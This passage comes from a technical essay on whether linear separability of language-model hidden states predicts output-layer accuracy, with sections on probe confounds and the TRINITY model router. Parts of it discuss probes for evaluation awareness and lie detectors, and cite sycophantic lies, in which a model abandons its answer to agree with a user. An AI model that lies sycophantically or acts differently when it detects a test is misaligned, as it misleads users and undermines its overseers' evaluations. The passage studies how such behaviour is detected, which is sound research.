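Either condition can fail while the classes stay perfectly separable. In the earlier example, class A has points at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and class B has points at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The output vectors (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B classify all four points correctly, but (0, 1) and (0, −1) get only two right. The second failure can occur even with the better label vectors. Suppose every point has a third coordinate equal to 1, the label vectors become (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and another token has the output vector (0, 0, 5). That token always scores 5, while the labels never score more than 1, so accuracy is 0%.

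With more than two labels, the limit becomes a weighted average of *S*\* over all pairs of labels. This limit is looser because every pair of classes can be separable even when no single readout separates them all.

The theorem applies to a finite set of hidden states, for which the limit is often useless. Yang and colleagues evaluated at most 1,000 inputs per dataset, and the hidden states of their main model, Llama 2 70B, have 8,192 dimensions. By Cover's theorem, practically any labelling of 1,000 inputs is then linearly separable, so *S*\* is 100% even for random labels.

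In the experiments, they therefore trained a logistic classifier on half of the hidden states and used its accuracy on the other half as a separability score. This score is more informative, but it isn't a strict upper limit on the output layer's accuracy. A classifier trained on 500 examples can miss the best direction, and the output layer could then beat it.

### The cost of a wrong direction

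How far accuracy falls below the limit depends on the angle between the two directions and on the spread of the hidden states. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, give a formula for two Gaussian classes in a plane, with centres at (μ, 0) and (−μ, 0). The standard deviation is σ₁ along the line between the centres and σ₂ across it. A readout whose direction is at an angle θ to the best one, up to 90 degrees, has an accuracy of:

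Φ( μ cos θ / √(σ₁² cos² θ + σ₂² sin² θ) )

With μ = 2 and σ₁ = 1, the Mahalanobis distance is 4 in every row of this table:

| σ₂ | Best direction | 45 degrees off | 60 degrees off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 57.9% | 54.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance and the best linear accuracy stay the same as σ₂ grows, so neither can predict how well a misaligned output layer will classify. Manifold capacity falls because it averages over random projections. That might make it a better predictor for a readout not fitted to the task, but it still can't identify the direction that a particular output layer uses.

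Real hidden states are probably closer to the last row, since a few directions often account for much of their variance. In 8,192 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the best one, and would classify only about half the examples correctly on a balanced task.

### Llama 2 with and without examples

Yang and colleagues tested seven models on six datasets, including film reviews labelled positive or negative and questions sorted into six types. They compared prompts with eight labelled examples to prompts with none, using the hidden state at the final colon. In Llama 2 70B, separability scores were similar for both kinds of prompt, but accuracy differed by about 80 percentage points. Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B were right 0.30–0.36% of the time without examples and 75–76% of the time with eight.

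Choosing labels at random would give about 39% accuracy, averaged over the six datasets. The models can do much worse because they choose from the whole vocabulary. The prompt "I like this movie. Sentiment:" doesn't specify that the answer has to be "positive" or "negative", so a model might continue with "good" or a line break. When accuracy is near zero, the highest-scoring token must nearly always be one that isn't a label. A badly aligned label direction alone would not explain such low accuracy, since even a random direction gets about half of two-label questions right.

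Yang and colleagues then disabled two kinds of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. At the final colon, an induction head attends to the labels that followed earlier colons and copies information from them. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. Yang and colleagues ranked all the heads by how strongly they showed each pattern and disabled the top 10%.

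| Llama 2 70B with eight examples | Accuracy | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| All attention heads | 80.57% | Baseline |
| Without random attention heads | 79.13% | Almost unchanged |
| Without previous-token heads | 33.11% | Much lower |
| Without induction heads | 2.50% | Largely unchanged |

Without induction heads, the model does almost as badly as it does without examples, although a newly trained classifier can still tell the classes apart. Adding these heads' average output to the hidden states from prompts without examples also raises accuracy substantially. These results are good evidence that induction heads move hidden states towards the output vectors of the labels.

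Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 also hardly changed separability, though accuracy and alignment with the label vectors improved.

In another test, the model had to answer with symbols such as @ and #, which the examples used as labels. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the main directions of variation began to match the ordinary label words at layer 24 of 80, but the symbols only at layer 45. Words and symbols then competed until the last layers, which probably contributed to the lower accuracy.

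These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the prompts did not list the possible answers. A current chat model told which labels to use would rarely answer with anything else, so the 80-point gap is unlikely to be typical. The gap also includes errors both from wrong labels and from tokens that are not labels. Comparing only the labels' scores would show how much of the gap comes from the label direction.

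A smaller gap remains in a newer model. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) gave Ministral 3 3B nine images from three classes, labelled with made-up words, and asked for the label of a tenth. The model was right 82.4% of the time. The researchers also trained a linear projection of its hidden states and assigned each image to the class with the most similar average. This method was right about 90% of the time at layer 16.

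Doubling the hidden states' components along 15 directions of this projection raised the model's own accuracy by 3.9 points, so the model was not making full use of those directions. But the loss may occur in the layers after layer 16 rather than in the output layer. Without the projection, the same class-average method did little better than guessing, so a simple geometric score can also make a model look much worse than it is.

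### Swapping output layers during training

He and colleagues distinguish between available information, which a probe can decode from the hidden states, and expressed information, which is reflected in the model's own scores. They measure expression by checking whether the model scores the correct answer above one wrong alternative. This comparison ignores all other tokens, and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

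They applied both measures to checkpoints from the 143,000-step training runs of Pythia models. The table shows results for prompts where the next word is a verb that must agree with the subject.

| Model | Example prompt | Probe, step 512 | Output layer, step 512 | Output layer, step 2,000 | Output layer, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | The keys to the cabinet | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
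| Pythia-6.9B | The judge by the street | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B | The keys to the cabinet | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B | The judge by the street | 98% | 48% | 93% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B | The author that admires the senators | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |

The same probes scored only 43–60% on untrained models, so the hidden states acquired most of this information during the first 512 steps. The 22% in the last row means the output layer usually scored the wrong verb higher than the right one, even though the hidden states separated the two cases perfectly.

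The delay was short for the simpler prompts, where the output layer had improved by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000. There was no delay with reflexive pronouns such as "herself", where the probe and the output layer improved together. At step 2,000 the output layer scored 90% and the probe 85%, though the two were scored on partly different sentences.

To test whether the output layer was limiting accuracy, He and colleagues applied output layers from other checkpoints to the hidden states of one checkpoint. For the "keys" prompts and the step-512 hidden states of Pythia-6.9B, the best output layer from any other intermediate checkpoint reached 49% accuracy. An immature output layer therefore can't fully explain the low accuracy. The hidden states separated singular from plural, but not along a direction that any of these output layers could use.

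Swapping the output layer did improve predictions of ordinary text. The output layer from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 by 1.50 nats, making the correct token typically about 4.5 times as probable. It lowered the loss on hidden states from step 512 by only 0.15 nats.

However, the text came from Wikipedia in nine languages, and English made up 2.3% of the predictions. For English at step 256, the same swap increased the loss by 0.73 nats, and the best swap reduced it by only 0.05. The large average gain therefore comes mostly from languages that are rare in Pythia's training data.

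He and colleagues also trained four models with 31 million parameters each. Three of them differed only in how fast the output layer learned. The slower it learned, the larger the early gap between a probe and the model's own predictions. The gap closed by step 1,024 in every model except the one with the slowest-learning output layer, where it closed by step 2,048. The models' final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another.

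This is more direct evidence that the output layer's training affects the gap, but each setting had only one run. The output layer also held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models.

On some tasks, the output layer still classifies less accurately than a probe at the end of training. On prompts like "The author that admires the senators", a probe on the fully trained Pythia-6.9B was always right, while the output layer scored the correct verb above the incorrect one only 75% of the time. The correct verb never had the highest score in the whole vocabulary, so the output layer's accuracy would be 0% if only that verb counted as right. Ranking another word first isn't necessarily a mistake, since "is" or "has" could also come next.

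The gap was even larger for comparisons between two numbers, where probes scored 99–100% and the output layer scored 45–63%. But probes on the untrained model scored 86–89%, probably because they learned a value for each number. High separability here therefore does not show that the model compares the numbers.

### Grokking and double descent

In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before its accuracy on test examples rises. Chou and colleagues studied grokking in small networks, including one-block transformers, that learned tasks such as addition modulo 113. In the hidden states just before the output layer, they tracked *N*\*, the number of random dimensions needed to keep the classes separable.

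About 20–80% of the total fall in *N*\* on training examples, and 5–50% of the fall on test examples, came before test accuracy rose. The hidden states were therefore becoming more separable, though in some cases only slightly, while the network's test accuracy was still very low.

Chou and colleagues attribute the delay partly to an output layer that fits the training examples too closely. Their main evidence is a score for how quickly a new output layer would start to learn from the hidden states. Before test accuracy rose, this score was much higher for training examples than for test examples. But the score depends only on the hidden states and the labels, not on the weights of the actual output layer. The difference shows that the hidden states were better organised for the training examples, but it isn't enough to show that the output layer contributed to the delay.

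Comparing the network with a new probe on the same hidden states is a better test. Chou and colleagues did this for a known case of grokking on handwritten digits, with only 1,000 training images and unusually large initial weights. During the delay before the network generalized, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests the output layer was at fault. But the probe's accuracy was falling, so the hidden states were getting worse too. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, both problems disappeared.

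They made the same comparison for double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again, using an image classifier trained on data with some wrong labels. A probe predicted the correct labels more accurately than the network did on both training and test images. While the network's test accuracy fell, the probe's levelled off, even though *N*\* rose. The same happened with the Boolean expressions. Someone who looked only at the network's predictions would have overestimated how much class information its hidden states had lost.

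## How can classes be separable for reasons unrelated to the task?

Classes are separable if the hidden states encode any property that differs between them, even if the labels describe a different property. Suppose every harmful request in a dataset is a command and every harmless one is a question. A readout can then reach 100% accuracy by detecting commands. Held-out examples from the same dataset follow the same pattern, so separability correctly predicts accuracy on them. But it doesn't predict accuracy on data where harmful requests are questions, and it isn't evidence that the model represents harm.

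A readout can rely on a confound even when it doesn't need it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for maximum-margin classifiers such as SVMs. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If a confound makes the second coordinate +2 for A and −2 for B, the widest margin comes from weights proportional to (1, 2). This readout is always right when the confound matches the label or the second coordinate is 0. If the confound reverses, a point in class A gets a score of 1 − 4 = −3, and the readout is always wrong, even though the first coordinate still separates the classes perfectly.

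### Reasoning types or datasets?

In June 2026, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* tested whether a model represents different types of reasoning separately. The study ran Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. Logic puzzles from LogiQA 2.0 stood for deductive reasoning, science questions from ARC-Challenge for inductive reasoning, and questions from αNLI about the best explanation of two observations for abductive reasoning. Linear probes on the last prompt token's hidden state at layer 32 of 40 predicted the reasoning type with 100% cross-validated accuracy.

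Each type came from a single benchmark, however, so "deductive" and "from LogiQA" describe the same questions. Probes trained to predict the benchmark also reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then used ridge regression to predict each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the hidden states (residualisation) and trained new probes on the remainders. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and the researchers concluded that format explains the entire separation.

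That conclusion doesn't follow, because the benchmark variable is identical to the label. Regressing it out amounts to subtracting each class's mean, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty. For example, if class A lies at 4, 5 and 6 on a line and class B at −6, −5 and −4, subtracting the means moves both classes to −1, 0 and 1, regardless of what separated them.

Once all classes have the same mean, logistic regression does no better than guessing, as in the earlier example with values of +1 and −9. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that, for any convex loss, no linear readout can then achieve a lower average loss than one that gives the same scores for every hidden state. The probes would therefore have fallen to about chance even if Qwen3-14B had three distinct ways of reasoning and its hidden states contained no information about format.

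The paper acknowledges that the regression may have removed real signal, and suggests regressing out only option count and response length. It also reports 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that uses only option count, which looks wrong because αNLI questions have two options and the others have four. Labeling two-option questions abductive and all others deductive gets 500 of the 750 right, or 66.7%.

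The higher figure would support the paper's case better, but option count still could not explain all of the separability. Probes separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, although both have four options. These benchmarks also differ in topic, vocabulary and difficulty (the model answered 73.2% of LogiQA questions and 93.6% of ARC questions correctly), so "format" is too narrow a name for the confound.

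The study also tested steering, which here means adding the difference between two class means to the hidden states while the model generates its answer. The test used at most 15 questions that the model had got wrong. Steering corrected 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same strength. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives *p* = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With 15 questions, the difference amounts to little more than one question, and a test this small could easily miss a real effect.

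A third test compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. The paper treats this as close to the 33.3% expected by chance, but with 750 answers it would be about five standard errors above chance. Topic might explain the difference from chance, since the comparison used the model's own hidden states.

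The study shows that reasoning type and dataset were completely confounded, so the 100% accuracy is not evidence that the model has separate reasoning types. The model may still have them.

### When can residualisation work?

Residualisation is more informative if the confound and the label are not identical. *Family lexicon*, a study of brain activity, used it to control for the length of the names participants saw. For each split of the data, the researchers fitted a regression from name length to brain activity on the training examples only, so that the test data could not influence the correction. They then subtracted the regression's predictions from the brain activity in both the training and the test examples.

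Residualisation still removes real signal when the confound closely follows the label. Suppose a confound with two values matches a balanced two-class label in 95% of examples, a correlation of 0.9. Even if the hidden states encode only the label, regressing out the confound shrinks the gap between the class centres by 0.9², or 81%. A drop in accuracy after residualisation is therefore hard to interpret. If accuracy stays high, the confound's linear effect can't fully explain the separability, though a nonlinear effect or another confound might.

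### Matched examples

A better approach is to collect data in which the confound varies independently of the label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a model is facing a test or a real user. The usual training data consists of benchmark questions and casual user requests, so format and purpose vary together. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: casual prompts from an evaluation dataset, and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as a test.

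| Prompts | Trained on the usual two groups | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual evaluation prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was almost perfect on the kinds of data it was trained on and wrong on nearly everything else. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone while keeping their structure barely changed the probe's output, so the probe was responding to the benchmark template rather than to formal language. Devbunova had also matched the usual two groups for length, which rules out length as the main cue.

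The second probe's results are weaker evidence that it detects purpose. Its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, and the groups differed in more than purpose. For example, all the casual evaluation prompts were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset. Four tight clusters in thousands of dimensions are normally linearly separable whichever ones share a label, so the probe could have learned to recognise the four groups without detecting purpose. It classified every opening line as a test, although a single line of dialogue gives little indication of its purpose. A casual evaluation dataset that the probe had not seen would be a better test.

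Another option is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the property of interest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic, with one prompt in each pair presented as a test and the other as a real request. This removes several confounds, but the test versions can explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so a probe could learn to detect those words without detecting subtler signs of an evaluation.

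Researchers can also change the property while keeping the suspected confound. *False Sense of Security* replaced the harmful content of malicious requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of the harmless versions as malicious. When the researchers also paraphrased these versions to change their structure, the probes usually classified them correctly. The probes had therefore mostly separated the original requests by phrasing rather than by harmfulness.

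### Text-only baselines and length

A control that takes less compute is to train a classifier on simple features of the text, such as word counts, without using the language model. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model computes anything beyond those features. In *False Sense of Security*, word-count classifiers usually exceeded 95% accuracy on data like their training data, not far below the probes.

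In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated such baselines for several well-known probing results. Earlier researchers had reported that probes on Llama-2-Chat predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy. A classifier that used only short sequences of words and characters reached 92–98%. Language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes. Garg points out that the probe results therefore can't show whether the model forms its own picture of the user.

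The same control would help test claims about topics. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* that texts on six scientific topics were linearly separable in 11 models, and interpreted this as evidence about how the models represent meaning. But texts on different topics also use different words, so the separability could reflect vocabulary rather than meaning.

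The result depends on which features the baseline includes. Garg illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, compared with 62% for a baseline that uses only the square's position and the number of moves so far. But the baseline reaches 80% when it also includes who first placed a disc on each square, even though it ignores all later flips. When the labels instead distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, a linear probe reaches 99%, far above the equivalent baseline of 81%. Othello-GPT's hidden states therefore do encode the effect of flips linearly, but the first probe's accuracy was not evidence of this.

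Text length is a particularly common confound. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) compared the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B on questions that require reasoning and questions that require recalling facts. In the first version of the data, the reasoning questions were much longer, and a classifier that used only length was right 96.5% of the time. Pairing questions of nearly equal length left only 20 examples, so Nabi drew on four datasets and balanced the two groups within ten-token length ranges, which gave 400.

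| Classifier | Accuracy on the 400 examples |
|---|---|
| Random labels | 48.8% |
| Length only | 64.8% |
| Weighted word counts | 96.0% |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 99.75% |

Matching the questions by length weakened one confound, but the classes still differed in vocabulary and topic because all the reasoning questions came from mathematics datasets. The probe made about one error for every 16 made by the word-based classifier. Nabi concludes that the hidden states contain more information for separating the classes than word statistics do, but acknowledges that vocabulary remains a confound. The difference in errors may have nothing to do with reasoning, since the language model already knew mathematical vocabulary from its training, while the word-based classifier had to learn it from a few hundred questions.

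### Do probes work on new datasets?

Testing a probe on a new dataset shows whether its accuracy depends on features of the dataset it was trained on. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truthfulness probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and fiction, and on several kinds of lying. When the test data resembled the training data, the probes scored above 0.95 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance.

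Some of these probes also worked on other types of data. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But probes trained on the five types of truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user, and a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitions. Another probe was trained on prompts that told the model to be dishonest, so that true statements counted as lies. It scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it tended to rank true and false statements the wrong way round.

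Each pair in the sycophancy data had the same question and user biography, and differed only in the answer the user preferred and the answer the model gave. Matching examples within a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on another dataset.

Separability within each dataset can't explain these differences, because it was high in all of them. The best predictor was how well two probes agreed, which Ying and colleagues measured as:

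(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B) / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of probes trained on the two datasets, and Σ is the covariance of the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. This correlation accounted for 98% of the variance in performance across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the cosine similarity between the weights. However, computing it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new dataset, and anyone with those labels could measure the old probe's accuracy directly.

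*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the weights of correctness probes were almost at right angles across tasks. That alone doesn't show that the probes have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues found similar angles for most pairs of datasets, including some where the probes transferred almost perfectly. This can happen because thousands of directions with little variance affect the angle but hardly affect the scores. The first paper's stronger evidence is that combinations of other tasks' probe directions did worse than a probe trained on the task itself.

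A probe can fail on new data even when the classes there are easy to separate. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained to detect correct answers on TruthfulQA scored 0.18–0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, while new probes trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) also found that probes could perform well when trained and tested on the same dataset.

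More training data from the same source doesn't necessarily help, and it can make transfer worse. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained lie detectors on hidden states and tested them on types of lies that were not in the training data. With more data, scores on familiar lies kept rising, but scores on new types held steady up to about 560 examples and then declined. On one type, detectors trained on 3,000 examples scored about chance, with 0.49 for a Llama model and 0.47 for a Mistral model. More varied data is more promising. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains together, and it performed well on every one, but this no longer tests the probe on an unfamiliar domain. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on three datasets instead of one improved Qwen2-7B's results on two held-out datasets by 31 and 28 percentage points.

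Garg's baselines also point to a convincing case of transfer. Earlier researchers had trained truth probes for two Llama-2 models on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A text-only classifier was 97–99% accurate within those datasets, so high probe accuracy there means little. But on statements about Spanish translations, the text-only classifier fell to 49% while the probes reached 97%. The mix of training data probably mattered. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements got 7% and 55% of "smaller than" statements right, and the text-only classifier got 0%, because the cues in the wording reverse.

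Probes can also still work after smaller changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model connects the wrong items in its prompt, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering information. Without retraining, the probes still outperformed the model's own confidence on average in all six models under each type of change.

A probe that transfers perfectly to new data can still rely on a confound if the new data shares it. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained to detect lies about geography, science or history each scored 1.000 on the other two subjects. *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned a surface structure common to all three.

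### Do interventions settle what the model uses?

A more direct test of the third claim is to intervene on a direction in the hidden states and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it scored right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain typically raised the odds of the right answer relative to the wrong one by about 5%. A direction that separated true from false across all the domains lowered those odds by about 7%. So the direction most useful for detecting falsehoods in many domains did not make the model more accurate. But the effects were small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge.

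Researchers often delete the direction a probe uses and treat a drop in the model's performance as evidence that the model relied on the probed property. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can also delete other properties. In the two-coordinate example, all the points lie along the direction (1, 2), so deleting it moves every point to zero and removes both the label and the confound. We could not tell from a drop in performance which one the model had used.

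Interventions can also help choose directions before training a probe. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) looked for a few directions along which swapping two inputs' hidden-state components also swapped the model's verdicts on whether the code was correct. When the language changed, probes limited to these directions scored 0.70–0.75 on Qwen3-Coder, versus 0.67 for a probe on the full hidden state. On a second model, gpt-oss, no method did significantly better than the others.

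## What did the TRINITY experiments on separability and a linear head find?

TRINITY is one of the few systems for which researchers have studied separability and a working head together. Xu and colleagues report that hidden states from different tasks are perfectly separable, and the states do separate the datasets. They also report that the system gains most where a classifier can best predict the head's choices, but this pattern is based on only four datasets. Their third finding, that a linear head becomes more accurate as synthetic classes move apart, follows from how they generated the data.

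### How TRINITY uses its head

At each turn, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B reads the question and the conversation so far. The head takes the hidden state of the next-to-last token and computes ten scores. Seven rank the candidate models, which include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and three rank the roles of planning, solving and checking. The process ends when a checker accepts the answer or after five turns.

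Training rewards the head when the final answer is right and uses no labels for which model to choose. The training method, sep-CMA-ES, tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that produce the most reward. It also adjusts 9,216 scaling factors inside Qwen3-0.6B. The training data come from LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH500 (mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and RLPR (general reasoning).

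### What could the SVMs predict?

Xu and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear SVMs to predict two labels, the task type and the model the head chose. They trained one set of SVMs on the hidden states and another on the head's scores.

| Label | Hidden states, linear SVM | Hidden states, nonlinear SVM | Head's scores, linear SVM | Head's scores, nonlinear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | 100% | 100% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
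| Chosen model | 71.3% | 77.6% | 78.6% | 78.3% |

Each task type is a single dataset, so the perfect accuracy has the same weakness as the result for reasoning types in the previous section. A programming problem and a multiple-choice question differ in format, vocabulary and length, and any of these differences could separate them.

The accuracies for the chosen model are harder to explain, because even the SVMs given the head's own scores reached only about 78%. If the head always chose the model with the highest score, its choices would be linearly separable by definition, both in the space of its scores and in the space of hidden states. A linear classifier could then reach 100% on every dataset, and an SVM could fall short only because of its training.

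Random choice is a likely reason for the SVM's errors. *How Fugu Is Implemented* (2026), an independent inspection of the released system, reports that the system can either pick the model with the highest score or turn the scores into probabilities and draw a model at random. If the SVM labels came from random draws, no classifier could predict them perfectly. For example, if the head gives the top-scoring model a probability of 80% on every question, any classifier is limited to 80% accuracy, however well separated the hidden states are. Multiplying all the head's weights by ten would make its draws almost predictable and raise the SVM's accuracy without changing the hidden states.

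The linear SVM was 7 points less accurate on the hidden states than on the head's scores, which also suggests that it had too few training examples for 1,024 dimensions. The head's scores are weighted sums of the hidden state's components, so any linear readout of the scores is also a linear readout of the hidden state. The best possible linear accuracy therefore can't be lower on the hidden states than on the scores.

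### Does SVM accuracy match the system's gains?

The SVMs predicted the chosen model much better on some datasets than on others. Xu and colleagues note that TRINITY's advantage over other methods is larger on the two datasets with the highest SVM accuracy. They acknowledge that the labels reflect what the head learned, not which model was best. They suggest only that more separable tasks "may be more amenable" to coordination.

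TRINITY's ablation study provides a check on this match. It includes versions of the system that still choose roles but send every question to one fixed model. The difference in performance between these versions and the full system measures what choosing a model adds.

| Dataset | SVM accuracy | TRINITY | Best single model | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 84.4% | 61.5% | 59.5% (GPT-5) | +1.9 | 5% |
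| MATH500 | 76.4% | 88.0% | 83.1% (Gemini) | +5.0 | 29% |
| MMLU | 67.9% | 91.6% | 90.7% (GPT-5) | +0.8 | 9% |
| RLPR | 54.4% | 40.7% | 43.0% (Gemini) | −2.3 | −4% |

In percentage points, the two most separable datasets, LiveCodeBench and MATH500, also have the two largest gains, though in the opposite order. With four datasets, the top two would match by chance one time in six. The correlation between SVM accuracy and the gain is 0.77, but four pairs of independent, normally distributed numbers would give a correlation at least this far from zero 23% of the time.

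The match also depends on the measure of gain and the choice of baseline. If the measure is the share of errors removed, which Xu and colleagues use for their headline result, LiveCodeBench falls to third place behind MMLU. On MMLU, TRINITY scores 91.56%, which is no better than the 91.57% from a majority vote over five Gemini answers. On LiveCodeBench, a gain of 1.9 points amounts to about three of the 175 test questions.

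SVM accuracy is also hard to compare between datasets without knowing how often the head chose its most frequent model, since always guessing that model may already score well. Xu and colleagues report that the head's choices on LiveCodeBench narrowed to three models after training, so the most frequent of them must have received at least a third of the questions, whereas the minimum with seven models in use would be a seventh. *How Fugu Is Implemented* examined a set of 37 test prompts, and the head chose the same model for 19 of them, or 51%. That set may not resemble RLPR, but if the head's choices on RLPR were similarly concentrated, the SVM's 54.4% accuracy there would be only slightly better than always guessing the most frequent model.

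Training influenced how varied the head's choices were. According to *How Fugu Is Implemented*, the training log shows that the head also received a bonus for spreading its choices over different models. A stronger bonus would probably have made the choices harder to predict, even with the same questions and starting model.

A better test would compare different hidden states on the same questions, and the ablation study includes two that would work. When the head used the last token's hidden state instead of the next-to-last one's, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 91.6% to 82.2% on MMLU, but only from 88% to 87% on MATH500. If separability predicts accuracy, it should also be lower for the last token, with the smallest difference on MATH500.

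### How useful is it to recognise the dataset?

Perfect separation of the datasets could help the head even if the hidden states contained no other information about a question. Based on the ablation results, a lookup table that sent LiveCodeBench and MMLU to GPT-5, and MATH500 and RLPR to Gemini, would average 69.1%, compared with 66.0% for GPT-5, the best single model, and 70.4% for TRINITY. Recognising the dataset would therefore be enough to achieve about 70% of TRINITY's gain over GPT-5. This estimate is slightly high because the lookup table uses the test results to choose the best model for each dataset.

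The same pattern appears on larger benchmarks. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) studied routers on RouterBench and SPROUT, which each combine several datasets. They represented questions by embeddings, vectors from a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Among a question's 100 nearest neighbours, 95.5% came from the same dataset as the question on RouterBench and 97.3% on SPROUT. Looking up the best model for each dataset was competitive with more complex routers.

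This strong separation stopped helping on new datasets. Torti and colleagues left out one dataset at a time. For each question in it, they found the 100 nearest neighbours in the other datasets and chose a model based on the results for those neighbours. They scored each choice by its reward minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty levels.

| Method on left-out datasets | RouterBench | SPROUT |
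|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Neighbours by embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Neighbours by hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

With embeddings, the router did no better than one that always used the same model. The neighbours mostly came from a single other dataset, which was rarely the one most informative about which model to choose. Hidden states from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worked better, although the neighbours still came mainly from one dataset. For SPROUT, the largest dataset's share of the neighbours even rose from 84% to 92%. The router's performance depended on which datasets were close together, and strong separation between datasets does not determine that.

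Part of the improvement may come from the format of the answers, because a question's hidden state was more often near those of other questions that required the same kind of answer. Torti and colleagues found that this does not fully explain the gains. If some models are better at multiple-choice questions, a head that detects them may also choose well on new data, so format is not always a harmful confound for a router.

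TRINITY beat every individual model on three of the four datasets absent from its training and tied with the best on the fourth, BigCodeBench. But the separability analyses used only the four training datasets, so they cannot show whether separability predicted this success.

### The synthetic experiment

Xu and colleagues used synthetic data because changing the separability of real hidden states, for example by adding noise, could also change other things. They generated points in 1,024 dimensions with seven classes, one for each model, and four clusters, one for each task. They moved the class centres apart while keeping the covariance within the classes the same, and trained the same kind of linear head on each dataset. Test accuracy rose steadily with the separability index.

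The paper does not report the number of examples, how the head was trained, the number of repetitions, how the seven classes were distributed over the four clusters, or the covariance within the classes. The synthetic data have the same numbers of dimensions, classes and clusters as the real hidden states, but the real covariance, which has dominant directions and heavy tails, may be very different.

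A simplified version shows what result to expect. It has seven equally common classes, with every two centres a distance Δ apart, and independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. We can place the centre of class *k* at *a* = Δ/√2 on the *k*th axis, since any two centres are then √(*a*² + *a*²) = Δ apart.

The best readout picks the largest of the first seven coordinates. The coordinate for the correct class is normally distributed around *a*, and the other six are distributed around 0. If the correct coordinate has the value *z*, each of the others is smaller with probability Φ(*z*), and all six are smaller with probability Φ(*z*)⁶. Averaging over all values of *z* gives:

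best linear accuracy = ∫ φ(*z* − *a*) Φ(*z*)⁶ d*z*

Here φ is the standard normal density. For two classes, the exponent is 1 and the integral reduces to the earlier formula, Φ(Δ/2).

The index also depends on Δ alone. The squared distance from each centre to the overall mean is 3Δ²/7, and the variance within the classes adds up to 1,024 over all coordinates, so:

*J* = (3Δ²/7) / (3Δ²/7 + 1,024)

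| Δ | Separability index | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
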